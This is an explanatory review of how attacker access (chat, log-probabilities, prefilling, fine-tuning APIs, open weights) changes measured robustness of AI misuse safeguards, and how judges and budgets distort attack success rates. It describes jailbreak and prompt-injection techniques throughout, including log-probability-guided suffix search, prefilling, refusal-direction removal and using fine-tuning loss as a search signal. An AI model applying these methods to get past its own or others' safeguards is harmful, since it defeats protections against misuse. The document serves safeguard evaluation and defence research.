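# How Attacker Access Changes the Measured Robustness of AI Misuse Safeguards

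## Access tiers, safeguards and how attack success is measured

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as working instructions for a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Many companies add filters, which are separate models that check the main model's input and output and block what looks harmful. Companies that let customers train a model on their own examples can screen those examples beforehand. Some developers also try unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest.

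Researchers test safeguards by attacking them, and the results depend heavily on the access tier, which is the set of things an attacker or tester can do to a model. Someone using a chat window is limited to input-space attacks, popularly known as jailbreaks, which change only the text the model receives. Someone who has downloaded the model can also use tampering attacks, which change its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) or its internal activity while it runs.

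### The tiers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts terms from software testing to describe levels of access to an AI system. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, internal activations and gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output), and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. "De facto white-box" access falls between grey and white. It lets an outsider run any procedure on the model through an interface but not copy it. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as code, training data and internal test results.

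Their list of techniques for each access level omits writing the start of the model's reply and connecting the model to tools. Commercial services have offered both, so finer access levels would better describe attacks on actual products.

| Tier | What the attacker can do | Safeguards that still operate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Write messages and read replies | Refusal training; the provider's filters; account monitoring |
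| Log-probabilities | Also read the logarithms of the probabilities of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) | The same as in chat |
| Prefilling | Also write the first tokens of the reply, which the model then continues | The same, but the attacker controls the opening words, where a refusal would normally appear |
| Tools, retrieval and long context | Also supply documents, search results and tool outputs, or very long inputs | The same, if the filters read this material too |
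| Fine-tuning API | Train a closed model on chosen examples without seeing its weights | Screening of the training data; any filters on the finished model; whatever refusal training survives |
| Full weights | Run, inspect and change the model | Only what the weights contain, and the attacker can change that |

The last row describes open-weight models, which anyone can download. A person who runs one on their own computer faces no provider filter and has no account for a company to suspend. Refusal training and unlearning are still in place at first, but the attacker can train against them or edit the model so that it can no longer represent the internal direction that triggers refusal (refusal-direction removal, or abliteration).

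Safeguards also differ between providers within the same access tier. OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI all sold fine-tuning access when Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked their services in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data that customers submitted, but Vertex AI did not, so an attacker there had one fewer safeguard to get past.

### What auditors receive

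An outside evaluator working with a developer's permission has different powers from an attacker. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divided the evaluator's powers into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They proposed three levels: AL1 (black-box access and minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access and substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They matched these to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in detail. Time can be the tightest limit. They report that the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

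Evaluators sometimes receive a "helpful-only" model, a version that does not refuse requests, or can ask the developer to switch the filters off. Testing this way shows what the model could do for an attacker who had already beaten the safeguards. A test on a helpful-only model cannot measure how hard the safeguards are to beat.

Access labels such as "black-box" do not show which safeguards a tester faced. Charnock and colleagues count querying a helpful-only model as black-box access, since the evaluator still only sends and reads text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists helpful-only models under outside-the-box access. An attacker in an ordinary chat window also has black-box access, but meets every safeguard the provider runs. Readers of a test report therefore need a list of what the tester had access to and which safeguards were on. Casper and colleagues similarly concluded that audit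 results cannot be interpreted without a statement of access. They also noted that an outsider with only black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. When an answer is blocked, the tester may not know whether the filter or the model blocked it.

Commercial services limit how many requests an attacker can send from one account, and they can warn or suspend accounts that repeatedly send hostile requests, as He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR*. An evaluator with a special arrangement may be exempt from those limits, while an attacker may have months to work and several accounts.

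### Attack success rate and the judge

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name is a little misleading because the rate normally counts requests, not attempts. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests 50 times and 40 of the requests each yield one harmful answer, the attack success rate is 40%, although only 40 of the 5,000 attempts worked.

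Some of the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. The requests included questions about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Only one of ten requests in the political activities category clearly asked for something that OpenAI's usage policy forbade.

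The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, two of them from 2023, with 50 requests per model and three judges. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that checked only for the absence of refusal phrases gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A classifier trained on human preferences gave it 62.7%. The third judge, a language model following a rubric for useful harmful content, gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. When the researchers read one set of 50 final answers, they found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, without refusing or providing any help.

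The classifier was not consistently more lenient than the rubric. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier gave a success rate of zero and the rubric gave 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked the rubric judge against independent human labels, so the disagreement alone does not show which judge was right in each case.

### The StrongREJECT score

The rubric in that experiment came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, obtained by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their score therefore measures the quality of an answer as well as the model's willingness to give one. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific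 (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. With the two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged, the score is:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but gets the lowest rating on both.

Researchers report this score in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some average it over all requests. Others, including Nguyen and colleagues, count each answer that scores above 0.5 as a success and report the share of successes. If every answer scored 0.6, the average would be 0.6, but the attack success rate would be 100%.

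To check the score, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.484 on average. The StrongREJECT rubric overestimated it by 0.012, about the same as a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests released around the same time. Although the tested models are now outdated, Murphy and colleagues still used the rubric in 2025 to score their fine-tuning attacks.

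Judges' scores differ partly because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so its willingness to answer was not in question. The jailbreaks that were best at getting ordinary models to comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The researchers found the same pattern when they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. An attacker who gets past refusal this way may therefore get a less capable assistant.

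A high StrongREJECT score shows that a safeguard failed on the requests tested, but not that someone could do serious damage. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so the score does not show whether the model can provide information that the attacker could not have looked up.

Judges also make mistakes unevenly, and this can create differences between systems that are equally safe. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is:

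expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems for which half the answers are harmful (α = 0.5) and the judge is right 80% of the time. For the first system, the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Their paper doesn't cover fine-tuning or weight attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Tampering can change how a model writes, so a judge validated on ordinary chat answers may make different errors on a tampered model's output.

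### Nested tiers and worst cases

Suppose access tier A permits everything that tier B permits on the same system. An attacker in tier A can then run the best attack from tier B, so the worst case in tier A is at least as bad. If V(T) is the highest success rate that any attack in tier T could reach with a given budget, then V(A) ≥ V(B).

Testers measure the success rate of the attacks they happened to run, not V itself, and that rate can fall as access increases. One reason is a poor search for attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treated such a reversal as a warning sign in tests of image classifiers. They reasoned that if an attack without access to a classifier's gradients did better than one with access, the attack with access had probably got stuck. They examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that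 seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were useless to standard attacks. With better methods, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

A tampering attack can also damage the model. Murphy and colleagues found that every type of fine-tuning they tested lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, although three other OpenAI models scored about the same as before under the main attack. If the judge's score depends on the quality of the answer, a damaged model that refuses nothing can score below an intact model under a good jailbreak. Such damage does not lower V for full access, because a person who holds the weights can always keep an unaltered copy and jailbreak that.

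The access tiers are only partly nested. Someone with full weights can chat with the model, read its log-probabilities, prefill its replies (write how they begin) and fine-tune it, but has to build any tools themselves. A hosted provider may offer log-probabilities but not prefilling, or the reverse, and its fine-tuning customers may not have access to the search tool in its chat product. Comparisons across models are also unreliable. If attacks succeed more often against one model's weights than against another model's chat interface, the difference may come from the models rather than the level of access.

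### What a failed attack shows

An attacker needs only one method that works, so proving a safeguard robust requires showing that no method works. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the system is to the best attack in that tier, provided the judge has not counted harmless answers as successes. If every attack fails, the lower bound is zero. The safeguard may be strong, or the attacks may have been weak. Casper and colleagues note more generally that no finite number of queries to a black box can guarantee anything about it without further assumptions.

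Adapting attacks to a defence can greatly increase their measured success rate. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one's design. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, based on tests that used fixed lists of known attacks or generic search methods with little computing power. With the adapted attacks, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the scoring. Some of the defences addressed prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, so the result is not only about misuse by users.

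### Attack budgets

An attack budget is the number of tries, queries, training steps or dollars that an attacker may spend. If each try on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that succeeds 2% of the time gives:

- 2% for one try
- about 18% for 10 tries
- about 51% for 35 tries
- about 90% for 115 tries.

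Nothing about the model or the attack changes between the first line and the last.

An average success rate hides differences between real requests. Suppose attacks on 100 requests have a 2% success rate on the first try. If each request has a 2% chance on every try, 115 tries per request will raise the attack success rate to about 90%. If two requests always succeed and 98 never do, the rate stays at 2% however long the attacker continues. A single-try test cannot distinguish these cases. Adaptive attacks also depart from the formula, because each try uses what the attacker learned from the last one.

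Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded under any of their judges. They then sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request at a common default setting for randomness. The success rate was 50% under the rubric judge and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. It was 100% when judged by matching refusal phrases, partly because some answers were incoherent. Sampling more answers also gives an unreliable judge more chances to be wrong.

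Published comparisons have often ignored the budget. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Its own method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the rival had one. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also notes that the standard rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole allowance. The paper instead discounts successes that took more steps.

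He et al. instead report the success rate within a stated number of calls to the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack in which a second language model searches through a tree of rewritten requests reached 60.5% within five calls, while one that makes random changes to the text reached 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the tree search reached 91.5% and the random changes 96.0%, so which attack is stronger depends on the number of calls allowed.

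Researchers disagree about how much computing power and how many model calls a test should allow the attacker. Nasr et al. gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence works at all, and they do not regard a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. He et al. consider unlimited calls unrealistic against a hosted model, given quotas and abuse detection. Both positions are reasonable for their own purposes, but the second is much weaker once the attacker has the weights, since no provider is counting the calls.

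Comparing two tiers therefore requires a stated budget for each, and the units may differ. A chat attacker spends more of the budget on every new request. Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs on closed models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours, after which they could send the altered model any number of requests. Which route is cheaper depends on how many harmful answers the attacker wants.

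## Chat access compared with access to token probabilities

An attacker with chat access sees only the text of each reply. Some services also return log-probabilities, which let the attacker learn more from a failed attempt but not change the model.

### Chat attacks on recent models

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 16 attacks that need only chat access. They ran them on six models through company APIs and on five small open-weight models on their own machines. They used 100 of 300 harmful requests: the 50 that a panel of 29 models answered most often without any attack, and the 50 it answered least often. GPT-4.1 mini was used to judge whether each answer contained potentially harmful content, without being shown the request. Hong and colleagues did not check its judgments against human labels.

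| Model | No attack | Average of 16 attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Through an API* | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0% | 9.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26.0% | 46.1% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 49.2% | 91.0% |
| *Run locally* | | | |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 29.5% | 80.0% |
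| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 90.0% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 85.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 71.0% |

The average understates what an attacker could do, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best one. Most of the fixed rewriting tricks had success rates near zero against GPT-5.2, but GPTFuzzer reached 41.8%. It uses an assistant model to rewrite prompt templates for up to ten queries, stopping when one succeeds. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest attack disguised the request as a coding task.

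Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. One attack uses an assistant model to turn the request into a description of a character. Its success rate against Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61%, depending only on which assistant model Hong and colleagues used. They then gave the saved answers to a second judge, the HarmBench classifier. It marked 83% to 94% as harmful when each answer was paired with the attack prompt, and 3% to 18% when it was paired with the original request instead.

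### When an attack confuses the model

Ministral-8B answered 55.2% of the requests when Hong and colleagues asked plainly, but only 24.8% on average when they used an attack. To explain such drops, they compared the answers to each request before and after the attack. Some requests went from a harmless answer to a harmful one ("newly harmful"), and others went the opposite way ("suppressed"), so:

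rate under attack = rate without attack + newly harmful − suppressed

On average, the API models gave harmful answers 10.3% of the time without the attacks. The attacks added 20.4 percentage points of new harmful answers and suppressed 4.2 points of existing ones, which brought the rate to 26.5%. The small local models started at 36.0%, gained 21.2 points and lost 20.3, ending at about 37%. The attacks therefore produced new harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups, but suppressed almost five times as many in the local models.

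Hong and colleagues attribute much of this suppression to failed task execution. Many of the attacks encode the request, split it up or hide it in a puzzle, and a small model may be unable to recover it. In two of their four printed examples, Ministral-8B returned an empty reply. In another, Qwen3-8B decoded the hidden word but did nothing with it. In the fourth, Phi-4 explicitly refused, so failed execution does not explain every suppressed answer. Where it does, the lower success rate offers no protection, because the attacker can ask plainly instead.

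The local models also provided a case where the measured success rate fell as access increased. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens, succeeded on 8.2% of requests across the five models, whereas they answered 36.0% with no attack. GPTFuzzer, which needs only chat, reached 84.6% on the same models. The GCG result is therefore evidence of a weak attack, at least as Hong and colleagues configured it.

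### Chat attacks with defences in place

Hong and colleagues repeated the 16 attacks on the API models with each of five defences in turn. The average success rate fell from 26.5% to 11.3%. The best defence, an output filter, lowered it to 2.7%. However, the filter also cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, from 89.2%, because by default it replaces any answer that contains no refusal phrase, whether or not the answer is harmful. SmoothLLM, which queries the model with randomly altered copies of the prompt, cut accuracy by just 2.8 points but lowered the success rate only to 22.8%.

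Hong and colleagues tested another defence, PrimeGuard, only on the local models. It assesses the intent and risk of a request before deciding how the model should handle it. PrimeGuard lowered the attack success rate from 37.9% to 6.9%, while the output filter lowered it to 2.5%. But PrimeGuard reduced accuracy by only 4.0 points, compared with 34.0 for the filter. Performance fell more on open-ended tasks, where two measures of instruction-following dropped by 9.9 and 11.7 points.

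None of these experiments gave the attacker log-probabilities from a hosted model. The evidence on what they add comes mainly from older models.

### How log-probabilities guide a search

A chat attacker who receives a refusal learns that the attempt failed but not how close it came to succeeding. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with an agreeable word, and a small change to the prompt raises the chance to one in 100,000. The attacker will almost certainly see a refusal both times, and would need to sample hundreds of thousands of replies to notice the improvement. An attacker who can read that word's log-probability sees it rise from ln(10⁻⁶) ≈ −13.8 to ln(10⁻⁵) ≈ −11.5 after a single query, and can then keep the change and look for another.

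Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used this idea to build an attack in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They wrote a prompt template that could hold any harmful request and added a short string of tokens at the end. At each step, a program changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the string and kept the change only if it raised the log-probability of a chosen opening word in the model's response. This procedure is called random search, and it needs neither gradients nor a second language model. Making the opening word more likely works as a jailbreak because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

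The search could use up to 10,000 steps per run and up to 10 restarts, though one run was usually enough. Much of its efficiency came from a technique called self-transfer, which uses a string that worked on an easier request as the starting point for a harder one. On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 steps took about 21 minutes with one graphics processor. With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 steps.

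The test set was 50 requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

| Model | Template alone | With search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
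| R2D2-7B, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2-7B, template with an example | 90% | 100% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, standard template | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |

All of these models date from before 2025, so the results are historical. They also differ in whether they show that access to log-probabilities helped the attacker. The Llama family is the clearest case where it did, because the template alone never worked and the search raised the success rate to 100%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is often listed beside Llama, the template alone was enough to reach 100%, so an attacker with ordinary chat access could have achieved the same result.

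GPT-4o falls in between. With the standard template, adding the search made little difference. A custom template raised the success rate to 72%, and adding the search raised it to 100%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had refined the custom template by hand while watching the log-probabilities for one example, so the 72% also depended partly on access to token probabilities.

Developers trained the R2D2 model to resist attacks that append a string to the request. The standard template and search, which have that form, succeeded only 12% of the time. A template that showed the model an example of a harmful answer succeeded 90% of the time before any search. A tester who ran only the standard attack would have concluded that R2D2 was robust.

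Other judges gave results broadly similar to GPT-4's. On ten of the models, the attack success rate was 90% to 98% when measured by a rule that looked for refusal phrases, and 86% to 98% when measured by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues caution that even a score of 10 does not always mean the answer would help an attacker.

Adding the search gives the attacker both the log-probabilities and many more strings to try. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not run the same search without the log-probabilities, so their table cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

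### Models that return no log-probabilities

Anthropic did not return log-probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on them. Instead, they tested Claude with a string that the search had found on GPT-4.

| Model | Template alone, one try | With the GPT-4 string, one try | With the GPT-4 string, up to 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% |
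| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% |

The borrowed string made a large difference on three of the six models, so token probabilities that OpenAI returned for its own model helped attackers against a competitor's. The string added nothing on Claude 2.0, because the template already worked.

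Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus resisted completely, but hiding token probabilities may not be why. They may have had better refusal training, and no outsider could run the search on them to find out. Hiding the probabilities also left other API features open to attackers. Andriushchenko and colleagues used one of these, prefilling, to write the start of the model's reply themselves. They reported a 100% success rate on all six models, although the judge had counted some empty answers from Claude 2.1 as successes.

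Withholding information stopped some attacks. Earlier researchers had used an OpenAI setting called logit bias, which raises or lowers the chance of a chosen token, to work out probabilities that the API did not list. OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported log-probabilities, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this made those attacks ineffective. Their own attack still worked with the 20 log-probabilities that the API returned.

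Noise in the log-probabilities was a smaller obstacle. When the researchers sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, with randomness turned off as far as the API allowed, the log-probabilities still varied, so an apparent improvement during the search could be a random fluctuation. This made the search less efficient, but it still reached 96%.

### A substitute signal from a fine-tuning API

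A provider may hide log-probabilities in one service and reveal something similar in another. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini API did not return log-probabilities, but its fine-tuning service reported a training loss for each step. This loss measures how far the model is from producing the desired output. If the attacker sets the learning rate (the size of each training change) close to zero, the model hardly changes, so the reported loss describes the original model.

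By comparing the loss with an average log-probability available from another Google service, Labunets and colleagues inferred an approximate relationship:

reported loss ≈ K(X) − log P(Y | X)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the output the attacker wants, and K(X) is an unknown quantity that depends only on the prompt. The attacker is looking for a prompt that increases P(Y | X), but changing the prompt also changes K, so a lower loss does not always mean a better prompt. For long outputs, the log-probability term dominates and the loss is an almost perfect guide. For short outputs, the researchers made sets of ten slightly different prompts and found that the one with the lowest loss was usually among the best few by log-probability.

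Google's service also returned the losses in shuffled order. But the shuffle was the same for every job of a given size, and the researchers worked it out well enough to match most losses to the right prompts.

Labunets and colleagues used the signal to strengthen prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). For each of 40 handwritten injections from a benchmark, they searched for token strings that would make it more effective. The attacker needed the fine-tuning service only to find the strings, which then worked on the ordinary model.

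They also ran the same search with random numbers in place of the reported losses, a control that the earlier study lacked.

| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with the real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

For each injection, the researchers reported the best result from any of the 45 rounds of the search, so even random changes had many chances to help. Random changes accounted for nearly half of the improvement on both models, and the real loss added about 21 points on each. The benefit of the real loss did not carry over to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model. Strings found on Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded there 86.5% of the time when the search had used the real loss and 82.5% when it had used random numbers, a difference within the margin of error.

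Each injection required 90 fine-tuning jobs, which took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

Labunets and colleagues argue that the same signal could guide any attack that needs a loss value, which would include a search for jailbreaks, but they did not test it on refusals of harmful requests. Refusal training might make the search harder. On both models, the attack did worst on injections that tried to send the user to a fake password page, succeeding about 10% to 20% of the time, and the researchers think Google had trained the models to resist phishing.

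Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google stopped customers from choosing very small learning rates and required them to train on at least four examples at a time, so a reported loss no longer corresponded to a single prompt. These limits also give honest customers less control, because they use the same settings and losses to tune their models. Labunets and colleagues also compared other companies' fine-tuning services and found that some had settings that did not rule out a similar attack, or had not in the past.

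### Which services returned log-probabilities

Labunets and colleagues found large differences in the token probabilities that providers returned in 2024 and early 2025. Cohere and GooseAI returned a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, while OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Google's Gemini API returned none, but Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, returned an average for each reply. Anthropic also returned none when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Claude. These companies may return something different for their current models, so researchers running a new test need to report what the API returned at the time.

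Researchers disagree about whether returning only a short list of token probabilities is a useful restriction. Labunets and colleagues say that the list gives too little information to guide a search effectively. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it was not a major obstacle, because a suitable prompt could usually bring the opening word they wanted into the top 20. The difference may arise because Andriushchenko and colleagues' jailbreak search needed the probability of only one opening word, while Labunets and colleagues' injection search needed the probability of an entire output, and any token in that output might be missing from the list.

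These restrictions apply only to hosted services. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has all the log-probabilities and can also use the token rankings to force the model to continue with tokens it would rarely generate.

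## Prefilling and the depth of refusal training

Prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply, needs neither a search nor a second model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it works because refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. Most of their experiments used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates are not estimates for current models. Later researchers have found the same weakness in newer models.

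### How a forced opening changes the reply

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole reply y₁ … yₙ to a request x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If the attacker writes the first k tokens, the first k factors no longer matter. The model chooses its next token from:

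P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₖ)

Refusal training can make a harmful reply very rare by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose that probability is 0.0001, and the remaining tokens have a combined probability of 0.5 given the first. An ordinary user would receive the reply about once in 20,000 tries, while an attacker who writes the first token would receive it about half the time.

### A base model that appears safe

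If refusals depend on the opening words, a model with no refusal training should also look safe when its answer is made to start with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They used 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

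| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a forced opening, the refusal-trained versions of the two models gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Forcing the base models to begin with a five-word refusal therefore made them look about as safe. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

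The refusal-trained models usually began their responses to harmful requests with one of a few stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of these requests, and Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The experiment shows that a developer could make a model look safe by teaching it little more than these phrases, though it does not show that developers had trained their models this way.

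### Measuring the change at each token

To find out where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each refusal-trained model with its base model at every position in a harmful answer. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. At position k it is:

KL(k) = Σᵥ P_trained(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [P_trained(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

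The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A simplified example divides the vocabulary into tokens that begin a refusal and all others. If the trained model gives refusal tokens a probability of 99% and the base model gives them 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the figures are 50% and 45%, the divergence is only 0.005.

The researchers gave the base model and the refusal-trained model the same harmful answer, which came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. Given the start of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

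Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such findings are compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings but do not prove that later training changes only a model's style.

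KL divergence also measures how much training changed the model at a given token, but not whether the change made it safer. Even when the value is large at a late token, researchers still need to attack the model to find out.

### Success by prefill length

Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the opening tokens of the harmful answers and let the model continue. The attack success rate was 0% with no prefill and 42.1% with five tokens, which accounted for most of the increase. It reached 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with 40, then fell to about 48% with 80 or 160.

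In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefills, up to 2,500 tokens, on newer models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They took the prefills from harmful answers written by a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply, and searched the next 50 tokens of each reply for refusal phrases. With a 100-token prefill, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of requests from AdvBench, the 2023 collection. With longer prefills, its refusal rate fell to between about 0% and 15% across four collections of requests.

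These refusal rates are not directly comparable with the earlier success rates, because a harmless, rambling answer counts as a failed refusal in one test and a failed attack in the other. An attacker who has 500 tokens of a detailed harmful answer has already obtained help elsewhere, so very long prefills are more useful for studying refusal training than for estimating practical risk. Shorter prefills are more realistic. Zhang and colleagues report that prefills of 100 to 200 tokens worked on Claude even when they contained only generic material that would be easy to write.

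### Why training acts on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training examples are partly the cause. The example answers people write for harmful requests do not start to help and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model for answers it generates itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to penalise what would follow.

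Bach and colleagues instead point to how training signals are distributed across a reply. The first tokens influence every later prediction, so weights that affect them receive corrections from many parts of the training loss. A late token contributes only to the loss for its own prediction, so it changes the weights less. They also argue that the signal for late tokens is diluted as it passes through a longer context. In their account, training therefore never finishes changing the model's later predictions.

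To look for unfinished training, the researchers identified "base-favoured" tokens, those that the base model considers more likely than the refusal-trained model does. The most common were line breaks, punctuation and the token that ends a text, rather than harmful words. Lowering the scores of these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B was writing cut the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. Results on most of nine other benchmarks changed by about one percentage point or less, although one on toxic language fell by 4.7 points.

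This intervention moved the model far from its base version at every position, with KL divergences of 6 to 10. The result shows that pushing a model away from the base model's predictions can restore refusals. It is weaker evidence about why the original training left those predictions in place, because the experiment did not vary how strongly training acted on each token.

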